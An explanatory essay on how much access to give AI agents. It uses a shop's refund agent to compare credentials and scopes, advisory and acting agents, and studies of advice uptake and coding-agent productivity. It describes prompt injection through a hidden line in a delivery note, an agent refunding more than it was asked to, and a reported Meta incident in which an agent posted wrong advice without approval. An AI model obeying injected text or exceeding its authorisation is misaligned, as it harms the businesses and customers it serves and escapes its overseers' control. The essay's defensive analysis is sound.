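# How much access to give AI agents: recommendations only, limited permissions or broad API access

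## What it means to give an agent access

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and chooses its own steps toward a goal. The tools are ordinary programs and services, such as a search function, a customer database or a payment company's refund system. Whoever deploys the agent decides which tools it can use and what it can do with them. Some agents only read what people show them and make recommendations, which a person then follows or ignores. Others have credentials that let them change records, send messages and move money before anyone reviews the action. The permissions that let an agent finish a job also determine how much damage it can do if it makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it.

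People use the word "agent" in different ways. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle its support messages. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for one pair of shoes, and she wants the second payment back.

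Her message goes first to the runtime, the conventional software that surrounds the model. The runtime combines the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored notes about the customer, and her message into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model can only produce output, so to look up the payments on her order, it outputs a structured request for them. This is a tool call, which is one request by the agent to a program or service. The runtime runs the lookup, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. The list now includes two identical charges of $80, and the model's next output is a call to the refund tool, with a payment number and an amount. Pirch and colleagues describe the same cycle for an agent that writes a weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete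 or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps, and then the customer gets her reply.

To move the money, the refund tool contacts the payment company through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The tool sends a credential with the request, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service. The payment company then does its own checks that the credential is genuine (authentication) and that it permits refunds on this account (authorization). If both checks pass and the payment has not already been refunded, the refund goes out.

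But the payment company knows nothing about the conversation or the shop's returns policy, and it can't judge whether the customer's complaint is true. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a parallel case with email. A user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice, but the system that issues the credential turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly, but it would also deliver the summary to Bob, because the credential doesn't include the restriction to Alice. Similarly, the shop meant to allow the refund of a duplicate charge, but the credential covers refunds in general.

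Something other than the service therefore has to supply the missing judgment, and the model is poorly suited to do so. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says that the model proposes a call and the system around it must decide whether to allow it. It says this applies to reading as well as writing, because both need permission even though their consequences differ.

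### Keys, tokens and scopes

A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. A scope can range from a single operation to a whole account, and the type of credential affects how precisely an owner can set it.

An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request. Any program that has the key can use it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one that sends the same key. Many keys give access to everything in an account, but some services let the owner restrict them. *Restricted API keys*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, gives the example of a key that can only read data about disputed payments. A thief who stole it could not create a charge or trigger a payout. Stripe recommends restricted keys over unrestricted ones, "especially when giving a key to an AI agent".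 An owner can also tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and Stripe's *API keys* mentions refunds as a typical job for such an agent. Tagged keys work like any other restricted key, so the protection comes from the permissions the owner selects, not the tag.

OAuth is a standard for delegated access. The owner of an account signs in with the service and agrees to let a particular program do particular things there. The service then gives the program a token that expires and is limited to those permissions, called scopes. The program never sees the owner's password. This is a clear improvement on a shared master key, but scopes are still coarse. The scope "email.send", an example from Surapani and colleagues, doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task for which the owner granted it.

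The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that gives agents a common way to find and call tools, so developers don't have to write a new connector for every service. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. An MCP connection does not itself determine what the agent may do in the service. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* page offers a choice between OAuth and an agent API key, and the chosen credential sets the limits.

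An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen with the credentials and tools within its reach, whatever its instructions, and it can be wider than any one scope suggests. Suppose the shop connects two payment tools, a lookup and a refund, and also lets the agent run commands on a server where a developer once left an unrestricted key in a settings file. The tool list shows two operations, but the key gives the agent access to the whole account. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe the same problem in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, using the example of whether a user named O'Hara can get at file X. Checking O'Hara's permissions for the file is not enough. One must also check whether O'Hara can change those permissions, and then whether O'Hara can change who may change them. An agent's effective authority can change even if nobody touches its code, since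 adding one tool may open a route that the existing tools lacked.

### From pasted text to an administrator's key

The shop could set up its refund agent in at least six ways. The dollar limit in the table is only an illustration.

| Arrangement | What the agent can read | What it can change | Who or what checks first | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends from pasted text | Whatever an employee pastes in | Nothing | The employee, who issues any refund herself | Ignore the advice |
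| Reads the records | Orders and payments | Nothing | The employee, as above | Ignore the advice; a leak of customer data is permanent |
| Drafts the refund | Orders and payments | Drafts in the shop's own queue | The employee who opens the draft and issues it | Delete the draft |
| Issues it after approval | Orders and payments | Refunds | The employee who approves each one | Recover the money from the customer |
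| Issues it alone within limits | Orders and payments | Refunds up to $100 | A program that compares the amount with the limit | Recover the money, at most $100 per refund |
| Holds an administrator's key | The whole account | Refunds, payouts, settings, other keys | Nobody | Impossible for some actions |

An agent in either of the top two rows is an advisory agent, which can read and recommend but cannot change anything outside its own conversation. An agent in the bottom row has broad access, meaning its credentials allow far more operations or cover far more resources than the task needs.

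Drafting and approval feel much the same to the employee, who looks at each refund and presses a button either way, but they differ in who holds the credential. When the agent only drafts, the employee issues the refund with her own login. The agent has no way to move money, so a fault in it produces a bad draft. Under approval, the agent's own software holds a live refund credential, and only the approval step keeps a tool call from reaching the payment company. If a bug skips that step, or the agent finds another way to use the credential, the refund goes out without her approval.

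The six rows can be read as steps of increasing access only because the example changes several things at once. An agent that reads every customer record and changes nothing doesn't simply have more or less access than one that sees a single order at a time and can refund up to $20. The first could expose the whole customer list, and the second could lose the shop a little money many times over. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, which involves human staff, permission to change records also comes without permission to read them all. An airline's reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he supplies, but he cannot print the list of everyone on a flight. The airline withholds the list so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

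The distinction between reading and changing data is less clear than the table suggests. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and may process them locally or send them to a hosted analysis service. Using the hosted service changes no records, but it discloses the data to another company.

How an agent's actions are checked is also independent of how much access it has, since an owner can attach human approval or automated review to either a narrow credential or a very broad one. Human approval is a person's decision to allow or refuse a proposed action before it happens. A forerunner is the "prescript", which appears in the glossary to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the full paper from which the airline example comes. A prescript is a rule that people must follow before they gain access, so that human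 judgment has a chance to intervene. In automated review, a separate model makes the decision. If a check fails, the consequences depend on whether the action is reversible, meaning that someone can fully undo its effects within a known time and at a known cost. Deleting a draft is reversible, but refunding a customer who has since closed her card probably isn't.

The practice of ranking automation by level comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers share control of remote underwater vehicles, and later writers credit them with a ten-level scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* in which the human does everything at level one and the computer recommends a single course of action by level four.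 At the higher levels of a similar scale on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the computer first acts only with human approval, then acts unless the human vetoes it within a short time, and at the top acts and ignores the human. Shneiderman (2020) objects to combining automation and human control in one scale and puts them on separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a high degree of both. The refund agent with a $100 limit fits his model better than a single scale because it works without supervision, within a limit that a person set and can change.

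### Telling an agent no, and giving it no means

The shop can set that $100 limit by writing "never refund more than $100" into the agent's instructions, or by adding a check that rejects larger refunds before they reach the payment company. The results are the same as long as the model follows the instruction. If it doesn't, only the check will stop the refund, provided the agent has no way around it.

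Pirch and colleagues examined agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and found that these agents keep their guidance, including security rules, in plain text files. The files influence the model but don't enforce the rules, so later text in the same conversation can override them. Surapani and colleagues therefore require an independent control that can deny or alter a tool call when the agent makes it, and they do not accept prompts or training as a substitute. Instructions are a poor way to limit what an agent can do, but they remain useful for the many choices within those limits, such as which of two duplicate payments to return.

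An instruction can fail even without an attacker. An agent overreaches when it does more than the user asked for or authorized. For example, a customer wants one charge refunded, and the agent refunds the entire order because that also resolves the complaint. Such overreach is easy to miss because everyone may be happy with the result. Zhou and Zhang warn that successfully completing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority.

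In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. For example, an agent might open a courier's delivery note to check whether a parcel arrived, and the note might contain a line in white text ordering a refund of the last ten purchases. The model receives the shop's rules, the customer's message and the delivery note as parts of one text, and nothing reliably marks the note as information rather than instructions. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mix trusted and untrusted material in this way. Surapani and colleagues class the attack as a failure of authorization, because the agent acts on a stranger's words with the authority of the person who set the task. The payment company receives a valid key and a well-formed request. A support agent cannot avoid this exposure, since its job is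 to read strangers' messages. But if it has no access to a refund credential, the most the hidden line can do to payments is make the agent recommend a bad refund.

The argument for limiting access is decades old. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer drew up five design principles in 1974 from his work on Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users, and expanded the article with Schroeder the next year. The 1975 paper lists eight principles, two of which bear directly on agents. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder write that its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

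The other principle is to start with no access and add permissions, rather than start with full access and list exceptions. Their argument is based on how each design fails. If the shop forgets to permit something the agent needs, the agent gets stuck and somebody soon complains. But if the shop forgets to forbid something, everything keeps working, and the gap may stay open until an error or an attack exposes it.

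Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires. A developer can determine this from a conventional program's code. But an agent chooses its steps after receiving its credentials, and Zhou and Zhang observe that two plans for the same task can need quite different permissions. The assistant with the report might need every permission its hosted-service plan calls for, even though the local plan would have done the work with far fewer.

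## What an agent is worth when it can only recommend

If the shop gives its agent no credential that changes anything, nobody has to predict which permissions a job will need, because an employee carries out each step with her own login. But the agent's recommendations have no effect until she acts on them. Even if the agent correctly recommends returning the customer's second $80 payment, the customer gets nothing back while the recommendation sits unread in a queue.

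### From a recommendation to a result

Advice has to arrive before the decision, and then somebody has to read it, believe it and carry it out. A simple formula keeps these steps apart:

V = u × a × g − c

In the formula, V is the value of the advice, u is the share of recommendations that people see in time, and a is the share of the suggested change that they then make. g is the gain if they adopted everything in full, and c is the cost of reading and weighing the advice. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from data.

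Suppose the shop's agent suggests new prices for slow-selling shoes, and following every suggestion exactly would bring in an extra $1,000 a week. The manager gets to 80% of the suggestions in time, moves each price half as far as the agent proposes, and spends $150 worth of her time reviewing them. The advice is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × $1,000 − $150, or $250 a week. A better model that raised the $1,000 by a tenth would add $40. Getting all the suggestions to the manager in time would add $100, less the value of the time she needs to read the extra ones.

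Multiplying by a assumes that half the change brings half the gain, which is often false. If lost profit grows with the square of the distance from the best price, moving the price halfway there captures 75% of the gain, because half the distance leaves a quarter of the loss. In a five-step repair, by contrast, an employee who carries out three steps may gain nothing, or leave the system worse than she found it.

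People may have good reason to move only halfway toward a recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses a standard model in which a person starts with her own estimate, μ, and receives a recommendation, S. She treats both as imprecise and settles on (μ + rS) / (1 + r), where r is how precise she believes the advice is compared with her own estimate. She therefore makes a share r / (1 + r) of the suggested change. If she trusts the advice as much as herself, r is 1 and she goes halfway. To go 90% of the way, she would have to think the advice nine times as precise as her own estimate.

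Liu and Sinchaisri also distinguish between whether people obtain advice and how much weight they give it, which correspond roughly to u and a. In their online game, 69 players each forecast a figure for a city, received numerical advice and then gave a final forecast. When two AI sources both offered advice, players gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. In some rounds, players had to take an extra action to get a personal assistant's advice. Some never asked for it, and others tried and failed to get it.

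### The pension experiment

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) measures in more detail how people respond to AI recommendations. The researchers recruited 400 employed adults in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pension plans leave the investment risk with the saver. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio next to their own and could revise their choice. A computer simulation of the final portfolio determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won, so both risk and return affected what participants earned.

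In the experiment, half the participants received an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, which put 30% of the money into a single product with the highest risk grade. The others received a conservative portfolio from GPT-4o, which put 40% into the two safest products. Both models worked from the same table. Participants knew that an AI had made the recommendation but didn't know which one. In each half, 100 people saw only the numbers and 100 also read a short paragraph of reasons. The models were current in spring 2024, so the results are better evidence of how people take advice than of what newer models would recommend.

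Because chance decided who received which portfolio, the researchers could measure how much of the difference between the recommendations reached people's final choices. They placed every portfolio on a line, with the conservative recommendation C at 0 and the aggressive recommendation A at 1. The position of a portfolio p, written as a list of eleven weights, is

(A − C) · (p − C) / ‖A − C‖²

After adjustment for starting portfolios, the group with the aggressive advice ended 0.368 further along this line than the group with the conservative advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.303 to 0.433. About 37% of the difference in advice had therefore passed through to the portfolios. The share was similar for several separate features of the portfolios:

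| Feature | Aggressive advice compared with conservative advice | Resulting difference between the groups | Share passed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.12 points higher | 1.22 points higher | 39% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 6.26 points higher | 2.15 points higher | 34% |
| Share in very-high-risk products | 20 points higher | 8.1 points higher | 40% |
| Number of products held | 3 fewer | 0.8 fewer | 28% |
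| Sharpe ratio | 0.07 lower | None detectable | None detectable |

Individual behavior explains most of the shortfall. Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) revised their portfolios after seeing the advice, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation. The average reviser made 51% of the suggested change, counting the few who moved away from it. When the 77 people who changed nothing are included as zeros, the average across all participants falls to about 41% (0.81 × 0.51).

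The 41% is close to the 37%, but the two figures need not agree, because the 41% measures each person's movement against their own distance from the advice, while the 37% compares the two groups along one fixed line. In the formula, a was about 0.4. The experiment fixed u at 1, since every participant had the advice on the screen before making the final choice.

Giving reasons had no detectable effect. Pass-through was 41% with a paragraph of reasons and 32% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Reasons could still help modestly.

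The Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by volatility, measures how well an investor is paid for taking risk. The result for this ratio is easy to misread because the two recommendations differed by only 0.07, which left little difference in quality for people to adopt. The experiment therefore provides much less evidence about g than about a. People did take on more or less risk depending on which model's advice they happened to receive. Their changes followed the recommendation they saw and had no measurable relation to the one they didn't.

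Choi and colleagues also found that 27% of participants believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. However, participants answered the question after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. The study also tested a single piece of advice about a hypothetical balance, whereas an employee who sees the same agent's suggestions every day can learn how often it is right.

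### Advice in working life

People at work often don't see advice in time or don't bother to apply it. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) gives an example from Airbnb, though the technology is now dated. Hosts could consult "Price Tips" and change their prices themselves, but the manual effort often kept them from following the tips. Airbnb also had a "Smart Pricing" option that applied its prices for the host, though business rules could keep a new suggestion from taking full effect. A suggestion with an "apply" button may therefore be worth more than a better one that the host has to copy by hand.

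The time spent reading recommendations is most visible in medicine. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) studies an arrangement in which an expert makes an independent judgment, and the AI then gives its opinion before she finalizes the decision. A tool called ClearRead Xray works this way, advising radiologists after their first reading of an image. The advice can improve the expert's judgment only when it contradicts it, and contradictions take time to resolve. The paper cites studies of radiology systems that were at least as accurate as human experts but did not consistently add value. Some led radiologists to worse decisions, and some lengthened the work without enough benefit. A second reading by another radiologist improves accuracy, but because of the cost, few American hospitals have made it routine.

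Their proposed remedy is an adviser that withholds advice when it predicts that the drawbacks will outweigh the benefit. It learns where a particular expert tends to make mistakes and how she responds to advice, and it may sacrifice some accuracy in other cases to help her with those. It added more value than conventional advisers in tests on real data, but the tests simulated the experts, so this is weaker evidence than a trial in a clinic.

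A field experiment in sales had a more encouraging result. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) used past transactions at an aluminum retailer to model how each salesperson priced quotes for business customers. Salespeople then saw their own model's price while preparing a quote and could adjust the quote or leave it alone. Profits on quotes with recommendations were 11% higher than in the control group. The model lacked the salesperson's private knowledge about the customer, but its advantage was that it applied the same policy every time, while the salesperson's pricing drifted. An adviser can evidently be useful to someone who knows more than it does. The model was a conventional statistical one, not a language model, so the 11% doesn't predict what an AI agent would achieve.

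### When an override helps

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated that the model would have earned more than the salespeople in most cases if it had set the prices alone, but that the salespeople earned more on unusual or complex quotes. They therefore propose a hybrid that automates pricing for some quotes and leaves others to people.

Older work on stock ordering fits the same pattern. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) summarizes research by Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), who found that store managers often changed the orders an automated system recommended. It also describes a field experiment in which an algorithm left fewer shelves empty than human buyers did, while holding less stock. Adjusting an algorithm's forecast can improve it when the forecast is poor or when the person has important information that the algorithm lacks. For example, if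 an employee at the shoe shop knows that a courier strike has delayed every parcel in one city, that is a good reason to reject a batch of recommended refunds for lost shoes, and a much better one than a general feeling that the agent is too generous.

A company can also try to sort good overrides from bad ones in advance. At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms set most prices and employees can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, point out that an override may correct a flaw or replace a sophisticated strategy with a cruder one. They ran two experiments covering more than 700,000 products. For one experiment, they used a forecast of profit margins to identify products on which human intervention was likely to do badly, and blocked overrides on those products.

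People who can override an AI's recommendations don't inevitably do it badly. In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave customers of a large European savings bank investment advice from either an AI alone or a banker working with the AI. The results went against the worry that bankers would override the AI inefficiently.

Measuring overrides also requires a long enough trial. When a pharmacy chain let its store managers set prices, they took two months to start doing it, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, so in a short trial discretion would have appeared to make no difference.

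### The same system as adviser and executor

To learn what the shop loses by restricting its agent to advice, researchers would give a single system the same jobs and randomly assign it to recommend or act. Few studies do this. The aluminum retailer study comes close, but its field experiment tested only the advice, and the profits from letting the model act alone are an estimate.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over its decisions. Earlier experiments had fixed the use of the algorithm in advance and found that such algorithms could raise prices in markets with human participants. When people could decline the algorithm or keep control of it, this effect shrank considerably and in some cases reversed. This hurt sellers who wanted higher prices and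 helped their customers, so the value of g in the formula depends on whose gain it counts.

Investment services are a looser comparison. Choi and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Rossi and Utkus (2024), who studied automated services that build or manage investors' portfolios. Those investors got better diversification and better returns for the risk they took. But the services were specialized products with different customers, and nobody can tell how much of the difference came from letting the software act.

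Keeping a person in charge can also make people more willing to use an agent. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output slightly. If the shop's employees would refuse to switch on an agent that issues refunds by itself, the realistic choice is between an agent that only recommends refunds and no agent.

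### Harm from bad advice

So far g has been positive, but when a recommendation is wrong, g is negative and the shop is better off if nobody follows it. A human reader protects the shop only to the extent that she rejects bad advice more often than good advice. But Wolczynski and colleagues review evidence that people reject accurate advice and accept wrong advice, even when the AI reports how confident it is. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), whom Choi and colleagues cite, found that the weight people put on an algorithm's forecast depended only weakly on how informative the forecast was.

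In an invented example, an agent recommends 100 refunds. Each correct refund is worth $4 to the shop in saved work and goodwill, and each wrong one costs it $80. Employees see 90% of the recommendations in time and accept 80% of the correct ones. Reading them all costs $50 in staff time. The table compares careful employees, who accept 30% of the wrong recommendations, with careless ones, who accept 80%. The last row shows an agent that issues all 100 refunds itself.

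| Who decides | Value if 5 of 100 are wrong | Value if 1 of 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Careful employees | $116 | $214 |
| Careless employees | −$64 | $178 |
| The agent alone | −$20 | $316 |

If the agent makes five errors in a hundred, careful review by employees turns the shop's loss into a profit. Careless review is worse than none, because the shop pays for the employees' reading time and they reject some good refunds without stopping many bad ones. If the agent makes one error in a hundred, the shop does best by letting it act alone. The example leaves out attackers and assumes that the agent's credential can only issue these refunds.

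An incident at Meta shows how an agent's advice can cause damage. In March 2026, Jyoti Mann reported in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that a software engineer had used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which gave some engineers access to company and user data they weren't authorized to see. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, the advice was wrong, the exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level.

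According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the incident along with the agent's answer. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, and Meta said that "no user data was mishandled".

Accounts differ on whether the agent acted or only advised. The Information says it acted without approval. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", in a statement that NDTV reprinted. The facts partly support both accounts. The agent overreached by posting the answer, since the engineer had asked only for an analysis, and a strictly advisory agent could not have posted it. But a person caused the exposure, using their own permissions, and the post itself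 exposed nothing. If the agent had been unable to post, the engineer would have seen the answer first and might have caught the mistake, or might have passed it on.

Clayton also said that a footer identified the author as a bot, that the employee knew this, and that the incident would not have happened if the employee had done other checks. This makes the employee responsible for checking an answer they had asked for because they didn't know it themselves. The footer showed where the advice came from but didn't help the employee judge whether it was right. A company that restricts its agents to advice therefore still needs limits on what the people who read that advice can change, and a second check on any change to who can see sensitive data, whoever suggested it.

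## What is gained when the agent can carry out the work

When the shop's agent recommends a refund and an employee agrees, she still has to open the payments page, pick out one of two identical charges, enter the amount and write to the customer. An agent with a refund credential does all of this itself. In the earlier formula for the value of advice, u and a both rise to 1 because nobody has to notice or follow the advice. The time the employee saves depends on how her work divides between deciding what to do, doing it and checking the result.

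### Deciding, doing and checking

In an example with invented figures, an employee spends 100 minutes on a task, of which 40 are spent deciding what to do, 50 doing it and 10 checking it. An advisory agent reduces only the deciding time, by 80%. An acting agent with equally good judgment also reduces the doing time by 90%, but it doubles the checking time because the employee has to check work she didn't do herself.

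| | Deciding | Doing | Checking | Total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 40 min | 50 min | 10 min | 100 min | 1 |
| Advisory agent | 8 min | 50 min | 10 min | 68 min | About 1.5 times |
| Acting agent | 8 min | 5 min | 20 min | 33 min | About 3 times |

The acting agent saves more time than the adviser as long as it removes more minutes of doing than it adds in checking. Here it removes 45 and adds 10, so checking would have to grow from 10 minutes to 55 before the advantage disappeared. On a task where the employee spent 80 minutes deciding and 10 each on doing and checking, the adviser would be slightly faster, bringing the total down to 36 minutes compared with 37 for the acting agent.

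Checking also limits the gain. Even if the agent cut the time for deciding and doing to zero, the employee would still spend 20 minutes checking, so she could never work more than five times as fast as before. Without checking, she would need only 13 minutes and work almost eight times as fast, so she would be strongly tempted to skip it.

### Finding the answer by trying it

If an agent can only give advice, its mistakes often go unnoticed until someone tries the advice. When a command it suggests fails, the user copies the error message back to it, gets another suggestion and tries again. An agent that can run the command receives the error message directly and can fix the problem before the user looks at the result, which can improve the answer as well as save the user some copying.

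*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements in an experiment. Twenty students had 40 minutes to work on programming tasks with each of two tools, in random order. GitHub Copilot suggested code and answered questions, while the students ran everything themselves. OpenHands, an agent, could write files, run code and browse the web. All the students used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent before. The researchers picked tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

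Participants solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. For correct solutions, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. With the agent's running time included, its tasks took 27.9 minutes, so they didn't finish any sooner than with Copilot, but participants were free for more than half of that time.

Copilot and the agent both wrote most of the first version of the code, so the agent's advantage was mainly in the steps around it. With Copilot, participants had to install the right software versions before they could run anything, which took one of them about eight minutes. The agent installed them without being asked. It also ran its own code and fixed many of the errors.

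The time comparison is weaker than it looks. For Copilot, the researchers counted the whole session, but for the agent they counted only the time between its last action and its response to the next message, which leaves out any time a participant spent watching it work. They also averaged times only over correct solutions, and nobody solved the two data-analysis tasks without the agent, so the averages cover different mixes of tasks. The difference in the number of correct solutions, however, doesn't depend on how they measured time.

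Just over half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and one complained to the agent that it had created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. This is one reason to expect checking to take longer when an agent does the work.

The agent in this experiment ran in a web application and needed no access to the participants' own machines. An agent can therefore sometimes test and correct work without credentials for live systems. For instance, the shop's agent could try a new refund rule on a copy of last month's orders without being able to move money.

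### Several agents at once, and overnight

The time an agent frees is useful only if the user has other work to do, such as starting more agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how customers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, usually keeps three or four sessions open at once. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging them into the main version of a program. Zhou's team uses these long runs for tasks with a clear numerical score, so that the agent can tell whether each attempt made things better or worse.

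Zhou works in auto mode, in which automated review replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to Vorwerck, Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who adopted it, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. Both figures are company data, and the adopters chose auto mode themselves, so they may already have been more productive or enthusiastic.

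The 25% figure also covers only the gain from interrupting people less often, not the whole gain from letting the agent act, because Claude Code could already change files and run commands under the old default once the user approved. If waiting for approval had been the main limit on these developers' output, removing most of the interruptions should have raised it by much more than 25%.

Some of the same customers give up speed when a mistake would affect other people or be hard to undo. Zhou goes back to reviewing the agent's actions himself when it comments on a colleague's code. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto checks every tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure.

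Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor. But over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded uncertain cases.

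OpenAI is cautious about what its figures mean for research progress. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects the tasks agents handle least well to take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks.

### How much of the extra work reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured output at successive stages: lines of code, commits (bundles of related changes), pull requests (proposals to add those changes) and releases (published versions of the software). The study covers autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit files and run code while the developer follows along; and autonomous agents, which take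 on a whole task and submit a pull request.

| Output | Effect of autocomplete | Added by supervised agents | Added by autonomous agents | All together, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
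| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

Letting agents act makes a clear difference in the middle of the table. Autocomplete raised pull requests by 11%, and supervised agents added another 65 percentage points. But the increase is smaller for released software, at 30%, compared with about 180% for commits.

The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier who never adopted the tool. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that adopters' commits settled about 23% higher. They treat that as an upper limit on how much of the effect could come from developers adopting tools just as they get busy.

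A harder problem in comparing advice with action is that the autocomplete data come from 2022 and the agent data from 2025. The models improved a great deal in between, so some of the difference between the columns comes from their better judgment. Claude Code's effect on its early adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, although users had the same power to act before and after.

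Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports a study that comes closer to isolating the effect of letting an agent act. In organizations that already used Cursor before its acting agent became the default, the rate of merged pull requests rose by 39% after the change, relative to the trend in organizations that didn't use the product. According to LeadDev, the study compared 24 organizations that used Cursor with only eight that didn't, and found no significant rise in changes that developers soon had to reverse.

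Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the work that arrives from the stage before with human effort. If the arriving work grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor

G = [θAᵖ + (1 − θ)]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when incoming work rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily incoming work can substitute for human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so incoming work substitutes very poorly, and p equals −3. If θ were 0.5, for illustration, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, tripling it by 24%, and an unlimited supply by 26%. Beyond the first doubling, extra code adds very little unless people also get faster at reviewing and assembling it.

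The same model implies that an agent is worth more the later it enters the process, because fewer human stages remain to reduce the gain. An agent that opens a finished pull request is worth more than one that only writes lines of code, even if both are equally quick. Companies therefore have an economic reason to extend an agent's access toward the end of the process, where its mistakes are also closest to the customer.

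A release may still have little value. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps from mid-2025 on but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

### The queue for review

The extra code creates a backlog for the people who have to approve it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose 2.31-fold.

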